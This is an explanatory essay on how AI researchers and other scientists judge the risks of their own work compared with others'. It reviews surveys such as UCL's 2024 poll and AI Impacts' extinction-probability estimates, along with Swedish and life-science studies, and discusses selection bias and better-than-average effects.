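# How AI researchers judge the risks of their own work and of other people's

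## What is being compared when researchers judge their own work

People who research or build AI systems, in universities or companies, have to form some view of how much harm their own project could do, called here an own-work judgement. They report it in ethics statements for conference papers and in answers to pollsters, and often they act on it without stating it when they choose their next topic. Many think their own work is benign and see the danger of AI in other people's systems or in what users will do later. Psychologists and sociologists have studied parts of this pattern, but mostly indirectly, because surveys seldom ask practitioners to rate their own project and other people's on the same scale.

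*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 survey that asked 48 professionals in natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with human language) how they keep others from misusing their work. One described choosing "niche tasks which (hopefully) can't be generalised such that they become harmful". In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 58% of the machine-learning researchers surveyed strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. The respondent who thought their own work was probably safe was judging niche tasks, while those who opposed other people's work were judging weapons.

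The remark about niche tasks described a precaution rather than complacency. The 48 as a group also thought their own work could do harm. Of those who answered, 77% called dual use (the capacity of research to serve harmful ends as well as good ones) somewhat or very important to their research. They also scored the tasks they worked on for vulnerability to misuse, from 1 to 5, and the averages ranged from 2.7 for text mining to 4.3 for language applications. However, only 46% thought about dual use often or always, and 31.8% took no steps against misuse.

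AI researchers who call their own work harmless, or say the real danger lies elsewhere, may be making different comparisons. They may mean that their project carries less risk than a colleague's, which anyone with access to both could in principle check. Or they may be comparing whole fields, such as machine translation and weapons research. Someone can believe that translation is the safer field and still suspect that their own translation project is one of its riskier ones. In *Bounded research ethicality*, Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög (2024) asked Swedish researchers to compare themselves with colleagues and their field with other fields, and the two sets of answers correlated only weakly.

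Researchers may also compare research with downstream use, meaning what others do with a method, model or product after its makers release it. This comparison is between two stages of a single project, and it places the harm in the later stage. A researcher who says "the model is fine, I worry about who gets hold of it" is not claiming that the model is safer than anyone else's. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, found many worries about downstream use, but respondents who worry about misuse of AI in general may or may not be including their own models.

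### When a benign answer is correct

Much AI research is probably harmless. Hagendorff (2020), in *AI virtues*, is otherwise highly critical of AI practitioners' moral self-image, but he grants that much basic research and many small applications have very weak ethical implications. Researchers are therefore not necessarily biased when they judge their own work harmless, even if nearly all of them do.

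Suppose there are 1,000 projects, of which 20 go on to cause serious harm, and suppose all 1,000 teams call their work harmless. Then 980 teams are right. Scored by correct answers, the group gets 98%, which is better than most experts manage on most questions. It has also missed all of the harm. Both statements describe the same set of answers, and someone who wants to defend the teams will quote one while a critic quotes the other. (A team that knows nothing to set itself apart from the rest should put its own risk at 20 in 1,000, or 2%. In conversation 2% tends to come out as "harmless", and that rounding, repeated 1,000 times, is enough to lose sight of all 20 cases without anybody being vain or dishonest.)

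The word "average" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the mean or the median. If each of the 20 harmful projects has a harm score of 100 and each of the others has a score of 0, the mean is the total score divided by the number of projects, or 2,000 ÷ 1,000 = 2, and 980 projects lie below it. So if 98% of the teams said their project was less harmful than the mean, they could all be right. The median is the middle value when the projects are ranked by risk, so at most half of them can lie below it. If all 1,000 projects differ in risk, exactly 500 are safer than the median. If 700 teams said their project was one of those, at least 200 would be wrong, though their answers wouldn't show which 200.

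Psychologists met the same problem in research on health. Their standard method is to ask people to compare their own chance of some misfortune with the average person's, on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely), and to treat a group average below zero as a sign of optimism. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of lung cancer, which about 6% of people in the UK get. If respondents knew their own future perfectly, the 6% who will fall ill would circle +3, and the rest might circle −1. The group average would be 0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76, so the group would look optimistic even though nobody had made a mistake. This false appearance of optimism is stronger when the harm is rarer. If 20 in 1,000 projects were harmful, teams with perfect foresight, answering the same way, would average 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × (−1) =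 −0.92.

Small samples make this worse because they often miss the rare cases altogether. A random draw of 50 from the 1,000 projects has about a 35% chance of containing none of the harmful 20, in which case all the researchers sampled would report no danger even if they had perfect foresight. Harris and colleagues controlled for such artefacts in five studies and found no remaining optimism. Their result concerns ordinary life events, so it doesn't show that AI practitioners are free of optimism, but it does mean that "most of them think their own project is safer than average" is weak evidence of it by itself.

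### What would reveal a bias

The most direct check is to have people with no stake in a project rate it on the same scale its own team used, and to do this for many projects. If the teams' ratings are systematically lower, one side is wrong. It could be the outsiders, who know less about the system, so their reasons matter too. Both sides must also rate the same projects. *The Researchers' View of Scientific Rigor*, a survey of scientists who do experiments on live animals, illustrates the problem with comparing different sets of work. In the survey, 44% of respondents said they had reported randomisation in their latest publication, while systematic reviews of the literature generally found it in 27% of papers. For sample size calculations, the figures were 18% and 0.5%. These gaps may exist because more careful scientists were more likely to fill in the questionnaire.

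Checking researchers' judgments against harm recorded later would be more conclusive but take longer. At a rate of 20 harmful projects in 1,000, an investigator has to follow hundreds of projects to see more than a handful go wrong. Someone also has to trace each harm to its source, which is hard when a thousand other teams have reused the method.

Asking every team in a sample where it ranks within that sample can show whether teams overrate their own safety, without outside assessors or a wait for outcomes. If clearly more than half place themselves in the safer half, some must be wrong. For this reason, Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019), in *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, consider questions about percentile rank the least ambiguous of the usual methods. The wording matters a good deal. Kim, Kwon and Chiu (2017), in *The Better-Than-Average Effect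 Is Observed…*, had 288 American students compare their abilities with those of an "average" student or of one at a stated percentile. For abilities that people find easy, the students took "average" to mean roughly the 40th percentile. A practitioner who claims to be more careful than the average researcher may likewise be picturing someone less careful than the median researcher.

The comparison group must also be the sample itself, because if careful people are more likely to take part, most participants may really be more careful than the median of their profession. If a sample fails the median test, some of its members are wrong, but the test does not show why.

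### Competing explanations

There are several possible explanations for the pattern, whether or not it is an error. More than one can apply to the same person, but they make different predictions, so evidence can in principle favour some over others.

Self-enhancement, the best known of these, is the tendency to rate oneself, or one's own group, above others on valued traits. Zell and colleagues pooled 291 samples with more than 950,000 participants and found a large average effect of 0.78 standard deviations. The effect is greater for traits that are vague or hard for others to verify, and it seems sincere, since people will bet money on their own superiority. It is strongest for moral traits. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2016) had participants rate themselves and the average person on 30 traits. On honesty, participants gave themselves a mean of 5.93 out of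 7 and the average person 4.44. Part of such a gap is defensible, because people know themselves better than they know strangers and have good reason to be cautious about strangers. After Tappin and McKay subtracted their estimate of that part, virtually everyone still had an inflated view of their own morality. If self-enhancement drives own-work judgements, practitioners should favour themselves more on vague questions ("how responsible is your team?") than on questions an outsider could check, and they should favour their field too. However, this evidence is about present traits, whereas "how likely is your model to cause harm?" is about a future event, and Harris and colleagues found little evidence of bias in judgements of that kind.

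A practitioner may also believe in what O'Donovan and colleagues call a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for the research and society is responsible for its uses. This is an ethical position that people can hold without flattering themselves. Someone who holds it should excuse a rival's model as readily as their own, so their judgements should differ widely between research and use, but not between their own project and a rival's. An outside rater who shares the view would also judge the project benign, so agreement between insiders and outsiders cannot prove that a project is safe.

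A less charitable explanation is that researchers judge their own work benign because their money and careers depend on it. Hagendorff argues that financial incentives let people treat an ethical decision as a business decision, and that they can then deny personal responsibility or point to worse conduct elsewhere. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) records the suggestion that talk of AI risk may jeopardise research funding and invite regulation. If this explanation is right, benign judgements should be more common among people whose salary or shares depend on the system, more common in public than in anonymous answers, and less common after people leave the company. Some practitioners say they would put principle above their job. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 31% said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons.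 But these are predictions of their own behaviour, and Hagendorff cites research in which people overestimated how ethically they would act.

Researchers could rate their own systems as safer than other people's without any motive to do so, because they know their own systems better. In *Error and Bias in Comparative Judgment*, Moore and Small (2007) note that people have more information about themselves than about others. Someone who knows they did exceptionally well or badly can reasonably guess that others did closer to average. So people believe they are better than others at easy tasks and worse at difficult ones. Similarly, a developer who has thoroughly tested a system and found it safe would rate it as safer than systems they don't know. A developer who has found something alarming would rate their own system as less safe, which self-enhancement would not predict.

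How common a harm is also affects the comparison. According to *Egocentrism and focalism unrealistic optimism and pessimism*, people attend to their own chances and neglect everyone else's, so they think they are less likely than average to experience rare events but more likely to experience common ones. If the same holds for AI, practitioners should rate their own system as safer than others when the harm is a catastrophe, but less safe when it is an everyday factual error. If self-enhancement were the only cause, they would rate their own system as safer in both cases. A survey that asked about both kinds of harm could distinguish between the two explanations.

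The last explanation comes from the sociology of technology and points almost the other way. In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) describes a pattern in which the people who make the knowledge are less certain of it than people one step removed, who use the results without having seen how they were produced. He therefore calls it an oversimplification to expect those closest to a technology to trust it most. The "trough" is the dip in uncertainty at that middle distance. The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe gives the insider's view in The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype*: "The more you know about models, the less you trust them". In AI, then, the engineers who train a model should express more doubt about it than the colleagues who sell it or build products on it, and confident judgements of one's own work should be most common among those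 colleagues.

Lahsen, who interviewed climate modellers and observed them at work, disputes part of this. Modellers were sometimes less able than some users to see the faults in their own models, and it was often hard to say who was a producer and who was a user. The same difficulty arises with a practitioner who adapts another company's model and is therefore both maker and user. Doubt also differs from worry, since an engineer can be quite unsure how a model works without being alarmed about what it will do.

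### Reading the surveys

Much of the evidence comes from questionnaires. Their response rate is the share of invited people who answer, but what counts as answering can vary. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors and report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the invitations.

A low response rate does not bias a survey if the people who answer resemble those who don't. If they differ, the result is selection bias. For example, if 200 of 1,000 practitioners worry about their own work, and 30% of the worried and 10% of the others reply, the survey gets 60 worried answers and 80 unworried ones. Worried people then make up 43% of respondents but only 20% of the practitioners. Kaffee and colleagues, who named the subject of their study in its title, suspect a similar bias. Of their 256 participants, 48 finished,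 and they expect that people interested in misuse were more likely to do so. Not all of them were sympathetic, though, and one commented, "Please don't ruin science."

Some surveys let people answer in their own words. Researchers then code the answers by reading them, drawing up categories and assigning each answer to one or more. The resulting percentages depend on how the coders define the categories. O'Donovan and colleagues, for instance, separate "malicious use", which is intentional, from "misuse", which is incorrect or inappropriate use. They count the answer that AI can be "misused in the wrong hands" as misuse, but another coder might well have called it malicious use. Free-text answers also record only what came to mind, so a practitioner who writes about criminals but not their own model may still think the model is risky.

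## Large surveys of AI researchers and what they fear most

Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) ran what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers so far, with 4,260 usable responses. They found respondents through AI papers posted online since 2020, so the sample includes social scientists who study AI and people who apply it in other sciences. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 81% were men. Only 8% worked in China, perhaps partly because the questionnaire was in English.

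Of the researchers surveyed, 87% believed that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% believed that the risks are greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. The two groups were closer on harms, and both put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top of a list of ways in which AI might make people's lives worse.

### What worries researchers most

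That list came from a survey of the public, so researchers could tick only worries that somebody else had thought of. O'Donovan and colleagues therefore also asked them, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. One member of the team sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories. The team then cut these to 51 and went through all the answers, assigning each to as many as three. These were the twelve largest categories:

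| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Poor performance | 4.0% |
| Regulation (too little, too much or badly designed) | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |

No single worry dominated, and 1.4% of respondents said they had none ("Nothing, it's just a software"). The category shares add up to about 137%, so either many people named more than one worry or the coders often put the same worry in several categories.

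Researchers at companies were somewhat more likely than others to mention hype (7% vs. 4%) and jobs (9% vs. 7%), while almost none of them mentioned environmental harm. They were also more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. This could be because a financial stake in AI makes people think it is safer, but people who already think AI is safe may also be more willing to work at a company.

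### Blaming users and blaming makers

Nearly 25% of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that in these answers, the technology and its creators are seen as neutral and the problem lies in how people use it. This is the main reason they see some evidence of a division of moral labour. They contrast these answers with a smaller number about the technology itself or the people behind it, such as hype, poor performance, concentrated power, training data, "black box" models and the profit motive.

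How much smaller that second group is depends on how the categories are sorted. Its six categories add up to 21.1%, and the four about use add up to 26.8% (more than 25% because some answers fall into two of them). Adding worries about technology companies (2.1%) and about irresponsibility (3.0%) would bring the second group to 26.2%, nearly the same as the total for use. Neither irresponsibility nor malicious use fits neatly into one group. The irresponsibility category covers users as well as developers, and the sample answer for malicious use mentions "profit-hungry corporations", some of which presumably build AI as well as use it.

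Karanam, the coder who read most of the survey answers, also has doubts about the word "misuse." In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, she reports that few respondents described a specific case, so it was often unclear who would do what to whom. She suggests that the word can be a catch-all that hides the question of who is responsible.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked directly about responsibility and were surprised that two thirds of respondents agreed that "the people who create AI systems" should have to answer for what the systems do in the real world. Anyone who strictly believed in a division of moral labour should have disagreed. The two findings are compatible, though, because someone can worry most about criminals and still want the company that supplied their AI to be held responsible.

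Neither finding shows how respondents rate their own projects. The open-ended question was about AI in general, and respondents may not count themselves among "the people who create AI systems". The sample included theorists and people who only use AI tools, who can easily agree that builders should be held responsible because they would not be the ones held responsible. Builders may agree just as easily if they expect their own system to do no harm.

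*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports a 2019 survey in which Zhang and colleagues asked 524 machine-learning researchers about other researchers' work. Respondents strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but objected much less to other military applications, especially logistics algorithms. A large majority also thought that machine-learning institutions should review research for possible harms before publication. This answer is more revealing than the one about weapons because such a review would also cover the respondents' own papers. Still, researchers could support review without doubting their own work if they were sure their papers would pass.

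### How many fear an existential catastrophe

Only 3% of researchers in the UCL survey worry most about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects. This result drew more attention than any other in the survey, and O'Donovan and colleagues present it as a corrective to the emphasis on such risks in the media, policy and AI safety.

The exact figure is 3.4%, or about 126 people, and it covers only the answers that the coders filed under that heading. Several other categories are close in meaning:

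| Category | Share of answers | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Alignment and control (whether AI does what people want) | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | 8.4% |
| Advanced AI (superintelligent or sentient systems) | 2.0% | 10.4% |

Combining all four categories triples the share to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use, the largest single category. This is an upper limit, because the same answer can appear in more than one category. The lower limit is 4.0%, which would be the true figure if everyone in the other three categories had also mentioned alignment and control. The categories about use added up to 26.8% but covered nearly 25% of answers, so overlap reduced the total by about 7%. The same reduction here would leave 9.7%, but the real overlap is probably larger, since people who write about extinction often give loss of control as the cause.

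Not everyone in this wider group fears a catastrophe, either. The sample answer for advanced AI is "I think the most interesting one is AGI" (artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual work), which doesn't sound fearful. The sample answer for alignment and control is about high-stakes decisions, which organisations could hand to today's systems. However, the total leaves out a category called "safety" (1.6%), where the respondent quoted warns that AGI is approaching and "we are not ready". Karanam writes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI, but she still regards such fears as a small part of the whole.

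She seems to be right about that. Anyone who merges the categories close to existential risk should merge the others in the same way. Misinformation, manipulation, fraud, low-quality AI content and the difficulty of telling machines from people add up to 13.4%, again before overlaps. Concentrated power, the profit motive and technology companies come to 9.2%. At this coarser level, fears about advanced AI are one of several medium-sized worries, well behind fears about use. The original 3.4% looks tiny largely because the coders used so many categories. The average category's share is 2.7%, so existential risk is above average.

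Researchers' greatest worries also vary with their opinions about AGI. About half of the respondents (51%) thought that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment and 2% about hype, compared with 1% and 10% of those who did not. Researchers who come to believe AGI is inevitable may therefore change what they worry about. These answers are from mid-2024. By October 2026, Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, described loss of human control over powerful models as an increasingly pressing concern.

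### Worry and probability

The 3% figure seems to clash with an older and equally famous one, according to which AI researchers see a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. It comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, that has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly since 2016. In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, obtained answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading venues. They asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each person saw one of three versions of the question:

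| What respondents had to estimate | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that future AI advances cause this | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes this | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The chance that future AI advances cause this within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers.

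These results are compatible with the UCL ones. Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% and the chance of serious damage from false information at 90%. All of them might say that false information worries them most. A survey like UCL's would then show that 0% worry most about existential risk, while a survey like AI Impacts' would show a median of 5% from the same people. The first survey records only each person's greatest worry, while the second records how likely they think extinction is, whether or not it worries them.

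AI Impacts' data fit this explanation. Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, and the manipulation of public opinion came second with 79%. Disinformation was also among the top harms that the UCL respondents ticked, so the two teams got similar answers when they asked similar questions.

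The probabilities are not very reliable. The second event in the table can't be more likely than the first, because destruction through failure to control AI is one way AI advances could destroy humanity. Yet its median was twice as high. Apparently people find a catastrophe more probable when the question includes a cause. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that wording can have large effects and cite an extreme example from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when they were first shown the odds of some rare events.

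Some researchers thought the survey was slanted. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Dietterich objected that many of them were written from the point of view of people who fear extinction, and that some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would kill everyone. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face noted that the six venues did not include the main conferences on AI ethics. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good with limited resources and often treats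 AI as a threat to humanity's survival. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking experts for a probability conceals how uncertain and divided they are.

Grace's reply to such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ* is convincing on one important point, that worried researchers did not produce the 5% median by being more eager to take part. The organisers mentioned only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation and paid people to respond, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Most importantly, respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%.

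That doesn't account for people like Dietterich, who open the questionnaire, dislike it and leave. According to AI Impacts, about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. In the worst case, all of them would have answered below 5%. Adding 15 such answers to every 85 received would move the median down to what is now about the 41st percentile. AI Impacts did a similar calculation for people who dropped out later, and found that the answer at the 45th percentile was still 5%. Sceptics who looked and left therefore probably had little effect on the result. Nobody knows what the much larger number of people who never opened the questionnaire think. AI Impacts puts its own response rate at 15% and UCL's at 4%, so most of the people invited are missing from both surveys.

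AI Impacts acknowledges that its questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, and that some written comments suggest literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the probability. It is therefore misleading to report that researchers see a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone.

### Newer surveys and the speed of AI development

AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024 but has described its results only as "coming soon", so the 2023 probabilities appear to be the latest in the series. In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked what speed of progress would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower speed, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping frontier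 development, meaning work on the most capable models. Ortutay and Sanders report that 64% of Americans polled in October 2026 said AI is developing too fast.

Researchers may well have become more cautious since 2023, but the two questions also differ in whether they affect respondents' own work. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally, so anyone who chose "slower" was also choosing to slow their own project. Most AI researchers don't build frontier models, so they can support a halt to frontier development without stopping their own work.

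### Whether researchers know the arguments

Researchers can hardly apply an argument about catastrophic risk to their own project if they have never come across it. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, most of them academics, about their familiarity with such arguments. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) Only 21% knew well or fairly well the concept of instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as preserving themselves, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which doesn't match the detailed results.) The alignment problem was better known, but 33% had at most heard of it.

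Respondents who knew AI safety concepts were more worried on average. Scalable oversight, for example, is the study of how to supervise AI systems that are more capable than humans. Of the respondents familiar with it, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" badly behaved AIs, compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that some scepticism about AI safety may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than from disagreement with it.

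There are reasons to doubt that unfamiliarity with AI safety explains these beliefs. The strongest correlation Field reports between the two is −0.30, so familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in belief. Worry could also lead people to read about safety, rather than reading making them worried. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, who know the terms from their work and are much more worried than the rest, so they may explain part of the correlation. Field also had participants read either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and found no clear change in their views. If ignorance were the main obstacle, the warnings should have had some effect, although a few minutes of reading is a weak treatment and only 87 people got past that stage.

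The answers were also less polarised than the debate about P(doom) suggests. Of Field's respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least 20% agreed with both statements if the same people answered both questions.

### High risk and high benefit

Mixed views of this kind may be the most common. For *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts*, Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped respondents statistically by their patterns of answers. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary of the results, the largest group of scientists (40.9%, compared with 21.2% of the public) was "ambivalent", meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 20.6% of scientists were positive, compared with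 4.4% of the public, and 9.5% were sceptical, compared with 25.3% of the public.

This helps to explain how the UCL respondents could be so favourable to AI and still have so much to say about its harms. In the AI Impacts survey, likewise, 68.3% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists also put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. So researchers who say AI will do more good than harm do not necessarily think it is safe.

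The optimism that surveys find among practitioners also depends on which ones take part. A Pew Research Center survey published in 2025 found that 56% of about 1,000 American AI experts had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 17% of the American public, although both groups wanted more regulation. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) found much less enthusiasm among 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public, most of them in Europe. Of these practitioners, 33% had a favourable view of the long-term impact and 51% had a negative one.

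In other words, about half of the practitioners in that sample work in a field they expect to do more harm than good. Loakman and Lin suggest that some may stay to steer AI towards better uses. If so, they presumably see their own work as an exception, which would be a fairly clear example of the pattern at issue here. But people also stay in jobs for the pay or because they find the problems interesting, and Loakman and Lin did not ask these practitioners about their own projects.

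### Training data and self-interest

Loakman and Lin's most striking result came from asking whether companies should be able to train AI models on publicly available data, such as social media posts and videos, "without explicit informed consent". Practitioners opposed this by 64% to 31%, and the public by 90% to 4%. Loakman and Lin present this as a result about copyrighted work. The question didn't mention copyright, although much of the material in its examples would be protected.

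Loakman and Lin see a potential conflict of interest among practitioners, who have well-paid jobs and can advance faster if data are free, whereas many members of the public expect AI to threaten their jobs. They also offer more innocent explanations. Practitioners may know how slow and expensive it is to trace and contact every rights holder, and they may fear that strict rules would give an advantage to companies in countries with looser ones.

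The survey is too small to show which explanation is right. The 31% amounts to about 24 people. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, the true share could easily lie anywhere between about 21% and 41%, which is still far above 4%. Loakman and Lin instead recruited through university email lists, social media, industry contacts, Reddit and a website where people exchange survey answers. People who volunteer for a questionnaire about AI may dislike AI more than the general public does.

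The UCL survey covered the same issue with far more researchers, whose answers were similar. One in four thought that companies should be allowed to train on any publicly available text or images, and more than 65% wanted either explicit permission or a right to opt out. The gap between researchers and the public is much less clear in the UCL comparison. 47% of academic researchers wanted explicit permission from the creator, compared with 37% of the British public in a separate poll, but 25% of the public answered "don't know", against 5% of researchers. Without those respondents, the figure is about 49% for both groups. The size of the gap therefore seems to depend mostly on how the public was sampled and what options it had.

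In the UCL survey, 43% of industry researchers and 47% of academics wanted explicit permission, and O'Donovan and colleagues found no significant difference between the sectors. This counts against a simple financial explanation, because if money explained practitioners' views, people in industry should be noticeably more permissive. It does not count against self-interest in general, since academics also need data and build careers on the results.

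Most practitioners in Loakman and Lin's survey opposed training models on data without consent, even though most stood to benefit from it. Most used chatbots and coding models at work, and companies generally train these models on data collected without consent.

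## Surveys that ask scientists to compare themselves with their colleagues

None of these surveys asked AI researchers to compare themselves with their colleagues. Researchers in other sciences have answered such questions, the largest group of them in Sweden.

In September 2022, Lindkvist and colleagues invited everyone at Sweden's state-funded universities who had a PhD or was working towards one to take a survey. Of these 33,290 people, 11,050 (33.2%) responded. They first read eight rules from the Swedish Research Council, which include telling the truth about one's research, being open about methods and commercial interests, and judging other people's research fairly. They then rated how well they followed good practice compared with other researchers in their field, and how well researchers in their field followed it compared with researchers in other fields. Both scales ran from 1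 (much less) to 7 (much more), with 4 meaning "as much as other researchers".

| Comparison | Better | Same | Worse | Average distance from midpoint | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oneself with others in one's field | 44% | 55% | under 1% | +0.65 | 0.74 |
| One's field with other fields | 29% | 63% | 8% | +0.31 | 0.35 |

The effect size is the average distance from the midpoint divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers vary. On average, respondents put themselves about two thirds of a step above their colleagues, an effect size of 0.74. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so this effect is fairly large. The preference for one's own field is about half as strong.

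### Whether the Swedish researchers were wrong

Lindkvist and colleagues conclude that researchers have an inflated view of their own ethics, because most people in a group cannot be better than its median. But only 44% said they were better, and they could all be right. Suppose that out of 100 researchers, one is careless, 55 are equally careful and 44 are more careful still. The median researcher is one of the 55, so all 44 would be correct to say they are better than the median.

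The answers are suspicious for a different reason, which is that almost nobody rated themselves worse than their peers. If respondents compared themselves with the mean, and the steps on the scale are equal, the ratings above and below the midpoint should cancel out. The 1% of respondents who rated themselves below the midpoint could lower the average by at most about 0.03 points (1% times 3 points), which is far too little to offset the ratings above it. However, the less careful researchers may be among the two thirds who did not reply.

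The ratings of whole fields are better evidence of bias. On average, respondents in the humanities, natural sciences, medicine and social sciences all rated their own field above the others. So did those in all 38 subfields with at least 30 respondents, although in 16 of these the difference was not statistically significant. Four areas of research cannot each be better than the average of the other three, so some of these researchers must be wrong, unless researchers in each discipline are judging the others by their own discipline's idea of good practice.

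Medical researchers showed the strongest tendency to favour themselves over their colleagues and their field over other fields. Strict ethics rules in medicine might justify their opinion of the field, but not their opinion of themselves, since their colleagues work under the same rules.

AI researchers may well have a similar loyalty to their own subfield, but the Swedish survey measured research conduct, not harm to society. Only one of the eight rules mentions harm to people, animals or the environment, and it concerns the way researchers do their work. Someone could follow all eight and still publish a method useful to criminals. Lindkvist and colleagues note that people tend to favour themselves more on good qualities than on bad ones, so a question about harm might have produced a smaller effect.

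### Life scientists and the risks of their own labs

Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025), in *Unmet Expectations*, asked about risks closer to those of AI research. In early 2022, they surveyed people at a prestigious American university who alter DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses. They invited 347, received 183 responses and kept 127 after removing people who rushed or failed attention checks. To keep the questionnaire short, they asked most participants about only one of three risks, chosen at random: lab accidents, deliberate misuse of a lab's biological material, or the release of information that helps others do harm.

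Participants rated how much harm their lab could do if its members were careless. In 71 of 91 answers, they said none or a small amount. Most of the 20 higher ratings were about deliberate misuse or the release of information. These risks are also the most similar to those of AI research, which mainly produces papers, code and models that others can copy.

Participants also reported how often they considered the risk in their own lab, and how often a typical scientist in their research community should consider it. Most fell short of the standard they set for a colleague. The table gives the number who met or exceeded it:

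| Risk | Faculty | Postdocs, students and staff |
|---|---|---|
| Lab accidents | 3 of 6 | 4 of 19 |
| Release of dangerous information | 4 of 6 | 4 of 22 |
| Deliberate misuse | 1 of 7 | 1 of 24 |

The samples are small and come from one university. With only 24 people, the true share of non-faculty who meet their own standard on misuse could be as high as about a fifth, which would still be a small minority.

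Unlike the Swedish researchers, these participants admitted to doing less than they thought a colleague should. They may still have considered their own labs an exception. Scientists who think their own lab could do no harm have a reason never to consider misuse, even if they think scientists in general should consider it every year. They may also have been busy or poorly prepared. Only seven participants thought that career pressures encourage scientists to consider risks. While 70% had received training on lab accidents, only 13% had received any on deliberate misuse and 7% on the release of information.

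A belief that the responsibility lies with others does not seem to explain the neglect. As in the UCL survey, most participants accepted responsibility in principle. Of those who answered questions about misuse, 82% agreed at least slightly that they had an unofficial responsibility to consider it, as did 93% of those who answered questions about information.

Kaffee and colleagues found that AI researchers also seem to call misuse important more often than they think about it. They think about it mostly while developing ideas or writing papers, and less often after publication. The life scientists found dangerous information least burdensome to deal with while designing a study (an average of 2.4 out of 5) and most burdensome while writing it up (3.3). Researchers in either field who first consider misuse when writing the paper have already done the work, so they have more to lose if they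 find a problem.

### Whether the low ratings could be right

Most of these labs were probably fairly safe, so many participants could honestly say that their lab had little potential for harm. Biologists assign labs a biosafety level from 1, for work with the least dangerous organisms, to 4, for the most dangerous. Of the 102 participants who reported a level, 98 worked at level 2+ or below, and none worked at level 4.

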